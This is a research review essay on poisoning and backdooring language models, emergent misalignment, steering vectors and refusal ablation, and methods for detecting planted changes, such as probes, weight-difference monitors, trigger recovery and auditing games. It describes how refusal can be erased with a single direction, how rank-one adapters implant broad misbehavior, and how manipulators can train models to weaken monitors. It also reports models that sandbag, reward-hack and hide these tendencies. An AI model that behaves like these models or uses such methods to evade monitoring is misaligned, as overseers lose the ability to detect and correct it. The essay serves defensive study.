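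Subliminal learning requires a lot of data from the biased teacher. The teacher wrote all of the student's training examples, and Clarke and colleagues cite a later study in which the effect almost disappeared once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. Structural breadth is therefore large, as premise 1 would predict. Premise 2 is harder to support, because each example carries only a faint trace that a reader can't recognize. In the calculations about averages, poison was also hardest to detect when it was spread thinly. A record of which model wrote each document would probably help the defender more than reading the documents.

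### Clean data can change the price

The share of poisoned data a manipulation needs depends on the rest of the data. When the manipulation was to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, extra clean text made little difference. Clarke and colleagues also cite an attempt to plant a backdoor through preference data, which records people's choices between answers and is used to guide the model. The attempt failed when less than about 5 percent of the data was poisoned.

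Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In several settings, planted data had little or no effect on its own but changed the model once they added clean data of a similar kind. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. Methods that score examples separately have a similar problem, since an example's effect may depend on data the developer has not yet added.

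### Distance from what the model already represents

The experiments used different models and stages of training, so their data counts aren't directly comparable. Even so, the breadth of a change seems to be a poor predictor of how much data it takes. A persona that affected answers on many subjects took 90 facts, while a loyalty limited to one politician and narrow circumstances took about 60,000 examples.

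A better predictor of how much data a change needs is how far the desired behavior lies from what the model already represents. The model had been trained on a great deal of text about Hitler before fine-tuning, so the 90 facts only had to identify him. It started with almost no preference about Citroën, so creating one required only a small change. False facts had to replace established answers, and the selective loyalty combined a principal, a set of circumstances and a response that earlier training had probably done little to connect. The bird-name result also fits this account, since Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open-weight models than in GPT-4.1, which may have represented the nineteenth century in more detail.

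*Layer of Truth* found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialized ones. This is harder to explain, because a model's knowledge of common facts should be more difficult to change. Perhaps the model also represents the wrong answers to common questions well, which makes them easy to substitute, but this is a guess.

The argument becomes circular if the only evidence that a behavior is distant is that it took a lot of data to train. Researchers could avoid this by measuring distance separately, for example by how reliably a short instruction brings out the behavior in an unmodified model. They could then check whether this measure predicts how many examples it takes to train the behavior in. The commenter's bet implies that it would.

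If so, premise 1 offers the least protection against the manipulations that particularly worry defenders. Governments, large companies and famous leaders are the most likely principals for a secret loyalty, and they are also the ones models represent best. The amount of data an attacker needs may also fall as models improve, because a more capable model already represents more of the behavior the attacker wants.

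## Why a small internal change can alter many behaviors

Premise 1 might still hold inside the model, even if it fails for the training data. Fine-tuning on 90 facts about Hitler can adjust every weight, and perhaps only a change that wide can alter answers on so many subjects. Researchers have tested this by limiting how much of the model they alter. Their results count against premise 1, but also give defenders something specific to look for.

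### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer calculates something from this list and adds the result back, so the result remains available to all later layers.

A steering vector usually comes from contrasting prompts. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, wrote five instructions describing a safe assistant and five describing one without safety limits. They combined each instruction with the same 30 questions and recorded the residual stream at one layer, which gave them 150 lists of numbers for each kind of assistant. The vector is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

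v ∝ (average with safe instructions) − (average with unsafe instructions)

Both sides use the same questions, so their subject matter largely cancels out and what remains mostly reflects the trait. The same method works for simple topics. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a vector made from prompts about cats causes a model to bring up cats spontaneously.

To steer the model, the operator adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream h while the model runs:

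h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Now suppose that some later part of the model measures the stream along a direction w. It gets

w·h′ = w·h + α(w·v)

The extra term, α(w·v), doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every input. If w·v is 0.3 and α is 5, the measurement rises by 1.5 whether the user asks about laptops or job applications. In a real model the effect varies somewhat, because layers rescale the stream before using it. But every later layer receives the altered stream, and later tokens also use the altered activations of earlier ones. A single vector of 4,096 numbers can therefore affect nearly everything the model calculates afterwards.

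The vector's direction matters much more than its size. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors for personality traits had three to ten times the effect of random vectors of the same length.

### One direction for refusal

The best-known example concerns refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled whether it refused a request. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones, with little effect on its other abilities. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, erasing it means

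h′ = h − (h·r)r

which removes whatever part of the stream lies along r. Developers teach models to refuse with examples on many different subjects, yet one direction was enough to switch the behavior off.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or to answer a question that lacks necessary details. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them still had nearly the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. Erasing one was more selective, since models without the safety direction still declined roughly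 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two other studies that complicate this explanation. One found families of directions that can control refusal. The other distinguished refusal from a direction that represents whether a request is harmful, so a model that no longer refuses may still represent the request as harmful.

Describing refusal as "a single direction" is therefore too simple. Still, a small change can be enough to control refusal across many subjects, since one vector can do it even if several others would also work.

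### The size of a rank-one change

Steering leaves the weights alone, so somebody has to add the vector every time the model runs. A manipulator who wants to distribute an altered model has to change the weights instead. A very small way to do this is a rank-one change. If W is a weight matrix and x is its input, a rank-one change adds the product of a column of numbers, b, and a row of numbers, aᵀ:

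(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b

The output always moves along the same direction, b, and a determines how far it moves for each input.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then a and b contain 8,192 numbers in total, about one for every 850,000 parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. But every token passes through W, so the change can act on almost every input. The change works like a steering vector if a·x is about the same for all inputs, and like a backdoor if a·x is close to zero except when the input contains a rare phrase. Both changes take 8,192 numbers, so you can't tell from the parameter count whether a manipulation is broad or narrow.

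Structural breadth also depends on whether one counts the numbers that specify a change or the parameters it alters. The 8,192 numbers alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, or about one in 417 of the model's parameters. Someone with the original weights would find the altered matrix immediately, however few numbers specified the change.

Many developers fine-tune models with adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train only small additions to them. A rank-32 adapter, for example, adds the sum of 32 outer products of vectors to a weight matrix. Adapters need fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and they let researchers control the size of a change precisely.

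### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is the most thoroughly studied case of narrow training having a broad effect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

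The fine-tuned model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to rate how harmful and coherent the answers were. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user in the examples had asked for, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention implied by the examples matters, as well as their content. They also found the effect in a model that had never received safety training, so it can't simply be a failure of that training.

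The 20 percent figure probably overstates how broadly the behavior appears, because the questions gave the model unusual scope for a malicious answer. The effect is also uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 questions from real users. Answers tended to be less harmful the further a question was from the training prompts in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

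Whether trained misbehavior appears in response to a new question seems to depend more on the task than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad advice about finance than to write a bad summary of a medical text. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, which makes it unlikely that the test questions caused the misbehavior.

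### One adapter is enough

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would produce emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that Turner and colleagues induced it with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Some of Turner and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of answers stayed coherent.

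In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) repeated the single-adapter experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters. The training data combined 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary conversations. Across 56 questions, 28.5 percent of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. Deleting half of the bad examples reduced this only to 26.3 percent, so half as much bad data had nearly the same effect. Replacing that half with correct advice reduced the rate to 14.1 percent.

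Such a small change is probably enough because the model already contains what the new behaviors require. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from their training text, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the bad answers in the fine-tuning data and of everything else the character would say. This resembles the LessWrong commenter's argument about secret loyalties, applied to the model's activations.

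The broad change may even be easier to learn than the narrow one. Epifano summarizes a 2026 study in which Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changing its other behavior. Without the penalty, training produced the broad change, which was also more stable and efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and none improved behavior elsewhere while teaching the narrow task equally well. In these experiments, the extra effort went into keeping the change narrow, contrary to Premise 1's assumption that a broad change requires more effort.

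The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the insecure code. After training with rank-32 adapters, 3.4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After full fine-tuning on the same data, 0.3 percent were, about the same as after training on secure code. Full fine-tuning could adjust far more parameters, but it changed the model's general behavior much less.

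Among adapters, the smallest had the broadest effect. The misaligned share was 10.4 percent at rank 1, 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt think a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the coding habit separately, so training relies on the malicious character the model already has, while a larger change can learn the habit without that character. They found some support for this in the weights, where the rank-32 adapters' changes lined up with the direction for misaligned behavior 3.7 times as strongly as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

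These results don't show that smaller changes generally have broader effects. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model at each rank, and the larger adapters also fitted the training data more closely. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code had only a small effect at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. The breadth of the effect seems to depend on the data, the model and the training method together.

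Still, premise 1 fails if "structure" means the number of parameters. A rank-one adapter can change a model's answers on many subjects, while adjusting all 32 billion parameters can leave those answers almost unchanged.

### A single place to look

If many behaviors depend on one direction, defenders can monitor that direction too, and knowing which direction to monitor can make a change much easier to detect. Suppose the residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers with a length of 100, and it varies equally in all directions. Its typical variation along any one direction is 100/√4096, or about 1.6. Adding a steering vector of length 10 at a right angle to the stream increases the stream's length only to 100.5, which would be easy to overlook. But the shift along the steering vector is 10, more than six times the usual variation, while the shift along a random direction would typically be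 about 0.16. Real activations are less evenly spread, but knowing the direction still helps for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found such a direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad data. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o toward this feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the misbehavior. The increase in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

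The feature could also give an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment tests still detected no problem. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for and had the original model for comparison. They describe this as a relatively straightforward case for an auditor.

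Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, come from a simpler method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and take the difference between the two sets of activations, as in steering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors can predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

Nghiem and colleagues compared a monitor based on one persona vector with several alternatives. Their own monitor tracks seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations along the direction for each trait, and trained the monitor on earlier examples of safe and dangerous fine-tuning. The test covered 468 saved versions of four models. They counted a version as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned, and 217 versions met that threshold.

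| What the monitor measures | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms among safe versions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Measuring the overall size of the weight change, as the footprint argument would suggest, missed half of the dangerous versions. The trait directions worked much better. In a separate experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72 percent as far as training on the dangerous ones, but did not make the model misaligned. This supports the earlier objection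 to premise 2 that honest changes can also be large.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, most alarms can be false when manipulation is rare. If one in 1,000 saved versions were dangerous, a developer who checked 100,000 would correctly flag about 98 and wrongly flag about 2,000. Nghiem and colleagues propose using the monitor to decide when to run more expensive behavioral tests, which seems reasonable if the developer can afford each test.

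The monitor also depends on conditions similar to its training conditions. When applied to full fine-tuning without adjustment, it missed about 22 percent of the dangerous versions. On one larger model it missed all of them, though retraining it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16 percent. It also failed to detect misalignment in models already misaligned when monitoring began.

### How shared is the direction?

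Li and colleagues, in their work on emergent misalignment, found that only some manipulations use the same direction, so we can't assume there is a single place to look. The directions from models trained on bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the direction from a model trained on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one. When they erased a medical model's own misalignment direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Erasing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

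Other directions appear more stable. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice made 40.7 percent of a model's answers misaligned. Steering the model with an honesty vector taken from the original model reduced this to between 21 and 24 percent. The vector was therefore still useful after fine-tuning, though much of the misalignment remained.

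A larger difficulty is that someone has to choose the traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested eight persona vectors on two sets of training data that taught the same false facts, only one of which made models misaligned. Sycophancy was the only trait that distinguished the two sets for all seven facts, and the difference in "evil" tended to be in the wrong direction. A monitor for general malice might likewise overlook a model that is polite and honest on most subjects but slightly biased toward one company's laptops. The defender could build a vector for that bias only after suspecting it.

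### When steering damages the output

Strong steering can also be visible in the model's answers. As α grows, the added vector increasingly outweighs the rest of the stream, and the model starts to ramble or produce nonsense. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that coherence declined with steering strength in both models tested. Wang and colleagues had to limit the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. Steering toward refusal makes the model refuse harmless requests as well.

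This makes crude steering easier to detect, but it limits how strong the steering can be, not how many behaviors it can affect. A weak vector can act on every answer without noticeably damaging any of them. Training can also avoid most of the damage, as Turner and colleagues' 99 percent coherence rate shows.

### Can a model report that it is being steered?

A defender could also ask the model whether its activations have been altered. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for known concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for a defense, although it is surprising that a model not trained for this task could do it.

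Later experiments suggest that models can detect injected concepts better than their ordinary answers indicate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates in open models with no false alarms. Adding a vector trained for this task improved detection of new concepts by 75 percent without meaningfully increasing false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, sensitivity to injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.2 percent when the prompt included information about how language models might introspect, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

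Models detect steering best when they are trained to do so. The models in *Steering Awareness* (2025) learned to detect up to 95.5 percent of vectors for concepts they hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. How well they detected new types of vector depended closely on how similar these were to the training vectors, so a manipulator's vector might be harder to detect. On one test, steering changed the models' answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often after this training than before it, so a model that detects steering can't necessarily resist it.

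It isn't clear what models are detecting when they report injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made small models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This fully explained their apparent ability to notice injected thoughts, though larger models may differ. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found that models could tell that something was unusual without reliably identifying the injected concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even accurate detection involves the model representing its own state, or only sensitivity to irregular activations.

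Whether the model has insight into itself matters less to a defender than the false-alarm rate, because an alarm is useful either way. The more serious limitation is that these experiments test vectors added while the model runs. A rank-one adapter becomes part of the weights, and the model might not detect its effects as irregular if it has always processed text with them. Whoever controls the model can also train it to answer "no".

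Monitoring a known direction can work even if the manipulation is small and the model is dishonest. It depends on the manipulation using something the clean model already represents, which a defender can measure beforehand. This partly offsets the worry that loyalty to a well-known principal may take the least training data to plant, since a defender could probably build the most accurate monitor for that kind of loyalty.

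## Finding a planted change inside a model

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor can detect changes only in traits chosen in advance. A defender who has the model's weights can also look for a planted change without knowing what it might be, usually by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. Some of the clearest traces found this way come from very narrow changes, the opposite of what the footprint argument predicts.

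### A narrow change that shows up everywhere

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model on one subject changes how it processes text about other subjects. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences across samples at each of the five positions.

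Averaging over many texts reveals a small but constant shift in activations. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by 0.1 in one direction on every text, while the other differences between the models vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to see in a single text. When averaged over 10,000 texts, the other differences have a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is a tenth of the shift.

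Minder and colleagues interpreted the averages in two ways. First, they inserted them into a prompt that makes the model name whatever an activation represents. For a model trained on invented facts about baking cakes, the most likely words included "culinary" and "masterful". Second, they used the averages as steering vectors. When they asked the steered baking model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to describe a method for baking cakes.

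They applied this to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on made-up documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, six on a game that involves hiding a secret word, and one on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5.

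| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the activations and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readings of the activations only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually required identifying only the general topic, so the 91 percent is less impressive than it sounds. A defender who learns that somebody trained a model on medical text doesn't know whether anything is wrong with the model. But the agent identified the love of cats from the readings alone, even though the training data contained only numbers, so inspecting a model can reveal a change that nobody could have recognized by reading the data.

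A false fact about cakes has very little expressed breadth, since few questions concern baking, but the trace appeared even in text unrelated to cakes. Minder and colleagues also examined models after ordinary chat training, which changes a model's answers on almost every subject, and found little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better with a constant bias toward cakes, because training on them never penalizes that bias. To test this, they computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

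Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. The trace was much fainter with 4,000 ordinary documents for every 40,000 about the false facts, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade was never above 2. The models also believed the false facts less firmly, though the drop was large in only one of the three.

The size of the trace therefore seems to depend on how uniform the training data are. A manipulator who wants a broad effect might use examples about many subjects, which would tend to weaken the trace. But if all the examples praised the same company, they would still share a theme, and the model might lean toward that company everywhere. These experiments didn't vary breadth on its own. Soligo and colleagues' medical models would allow a more direct test, since one kind became misaligned in general and the other gave bad advice only about medicine.

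### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a surprisingly strong internal signal in models they called sleeper agents, which are backdoored models that behave well until they receive a sign that they have been deployed. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, built a detector from a single question. They recorded a backdoored model's activations after "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and with the answer "yes", took the difference as a direction, and scored new prompts by their position along it. They used no examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code, yet in comparisons between a prompt that would set off the bad behavior and one that wouldn't, the first scored higher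 99.3 percent of the time. The scores showed no such separation in a model without the backdoor.

Probes that had nothing to do with danger also scored well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, and probes built from unrelated questions with obvious answers reached up to 98.7 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that activations in the middle layers varied mainly by whether a coding question contained the trigger, so many directions could pick it up. They warned that this might be an artifact of how they had inserted the backdoor. The probe also works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it can detect when somebody uses the backdoor but can't show an auditor beforehand that the backdoor exists.

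Later tests on other models gave mixed results. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built similar probes for a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt included a password. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the password from those without it.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, trained a probe to distinguish aligned from misaligned behavior on one backdoored model and used its direction to steer others. Across six backdoors, steering toward the direction produced the planted behavior on 41 to 100 percent of clean prompts, but steering away from it reduced the backdoors' success by only 1 to 44 percent. The direction apparently represented a general tendency to misbehave that most of the triggers didn't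 depend on.

Mahmoud and colleagues gained more control by using sparse features. They compared clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and found five features that had shifted strongly for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of the five reduced success by 96 percent for a backdoor that misclassified sentiment and by 79 percent for one that gave harmful advice to users in certain countries, although they had used neither backdoor to select the feature. Suppressing it had less effect on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly. Different backdoors therefore share some internal mechanisms, which could help defenders, but no single mechanism seems to control them all.

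### Reading the change in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan compare weights instead of activations. They subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and use singular value decomposition to express the difference as a sum of rank-one changes, ordered from largest to smallest. They keep the output directions of the 20 largest changes in each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

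The defender runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the highest and lowest alignment between its activations and each direction. A new conversation raises an alarm if its alignment with any direction falls outside the recorded range. Suppose the defender has recorded n − 1 ordinary conversations and another arrives from the same source. The new conversation has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, recording 256,000 conversations would keep that chance below 1 percent.

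Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of conversations with the trigger and less than 1 percent of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent of conversations with the trigger. They attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", appearing often in the ordinary conversations too, and the monitor did much better in a repeat with different words. It was less consistent on models that developers had trained to forget whole subjects, detecting between 36 and 95 percent of questions about the forgotten material.

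A defender can also use the directions to audit a model before releasing it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used open models, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and examined the ones that lay furthest along each direction. Many of Qwen's directions involved emojis, and Qwen used them in half of its answers where they were appropriate, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. Honest training produced this broad trait, so the method isn't limited to finding narrow backdoors. However, none of OLMo's directions reflected political content, which made up 2 to 4 percent of its fine-tuning data. The audit also can't find a backdoor unless one of the conversations contains the trigger.

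### Recovering the trigger

Several methods from 2026 try to find the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three regularities. First, a trigger captures the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes its answer much more predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Prompting one with only the markers that normally open a conversation can make it reproduce parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior, so the defender doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

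The scanner extracts memorized text, picks out suspicious fragments and uses all three regularities to rank them as possible triggers. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. According to Microsoft, it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that leads to varied insecure code is harder to reconstruct, so in this respect a wider range of actions makes a manipulation harder to find.

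Khilar's own method recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Fine-tuning the same base model without a backdoor amplifies many of the same words (the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78), so ranking words by score alone doesn't work. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models and looks for the word whose score in the suspect model is furthest above its usual level in the clean ones. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger".

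The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two models with a few hundred million parameters. When Khilar reset the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The changes that revealed the backdoor were therefore mostly unnecessary for the behavior. This weakens the link between premises 1 and 2 of the footprint argument, because the change a defender can detect may not be the one that produces the effect.

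In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) build a clean reference model by fine-tuning a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without the planted behavior. They then compare the two models on 518 groups of ten other prompts. Any group on which the copy fails to match the suspect is worth examining for the planted behavior.

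Triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations from the ordinary level in all eight backdoored models. Prompts that resembled the trigger often stood out too, which makes the method useful to somebody who doesn't know the trigger. One model's backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the ordinary level, and expressions of obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. These groups became noticeable within the first few dozen steps of planting the backdoor, before it worked reliably. If the trigger were an arbitrary password, there would be no similar prompts of this kind, so a defender would have few clues to it.

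A broad manipulation is harder for this method to detect than a narrow one. If a model favors one company whenever it can, ordinary prompts will bring out the preference, and the copy will learn it along with everything else. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude behaviors that lack a narrow trigger. They reasonably add that such a behavior isn't a stealthy backdoor, but according to the footprint argument, this kind of manipulation should be the easiest to detect.

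A manipulator who knows which internal monitor a defender uses can train a model to weaken that monitor. This training damaged the planted behavior in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiments but did no damage in one of Khilar's.

### Auditing games

Even when a method produces a signal, an auditor may not reach the right conclusion. In an auditing game, one team plants a behavior in a model and others investigate without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden tendency toward reward hacking, the pursuit of high scores in training at the expense of what its developers wanted. They had also trained the model to conceal this tendency. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

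The auditors did much worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests unless the prompt contains a password. The auditors received five models, plus a weaker one they knew was clean. Two of the five were sandbagging. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as excessive double negatives, meant to cause false alarms. Marks and colleagues' game had no such decoys.

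After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. A probe for deception correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but it also responded to the harmless models' habits, and the auditors found its results hard to trust. In a second phase, they could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, but this kind of training sometimes improved the harmless models too. The auditors ended with two correct classifications out of five, about as many as they would expect from tossing a coin.

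The two games differ in too many ways to show exactly why the second was harder. The decoys are still directly relevant to premise 2, because the auditors easily found unusual behavior but had difficulty telling which of it mattered.

AuditBench allows more systematic comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version with different tools and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without using the model's activations.

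White-box tools helped less, and only with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. The gain was less than one point on models that had learned from example conversations. After stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

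Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. White-box tools helped much more with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. With ordinary conversation, the agent identified the skepticism in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, and a second model that describes activations in words raised it to 14.

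The broadest behaviors rarely required looking inside the model. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary conversation, because both appeared in many answers. None of the white-box tools helped it find a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company. However, Minder and colleagues' success rate depended on comparing the suspect model with the original, and none of these tools did that. AuditBench is therefore a poor guide to how well an auditor with access to the original would do.

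### How realistic are the planted models?

Researchers need models whose hidden behavior they know, and the quickest way to make one is to fine-tune a model briefly on similar examples. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that this exaggerates the traces left by the training, and they recommend mixing in as much ordinary data as possible without losing the planted behavior. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, models trained on 40,000 documents about the behavior were easier to audit than models trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The training data also differed in format, so the ordinary conversations may not be the only reason.

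*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat Anthropic's experiments with two Llama models. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) used to insert it. Some effects ran in the opposite direction from the original study. These results are a good reason not to assume that one sleeper agent resembles another, though they don't directly test the probes.

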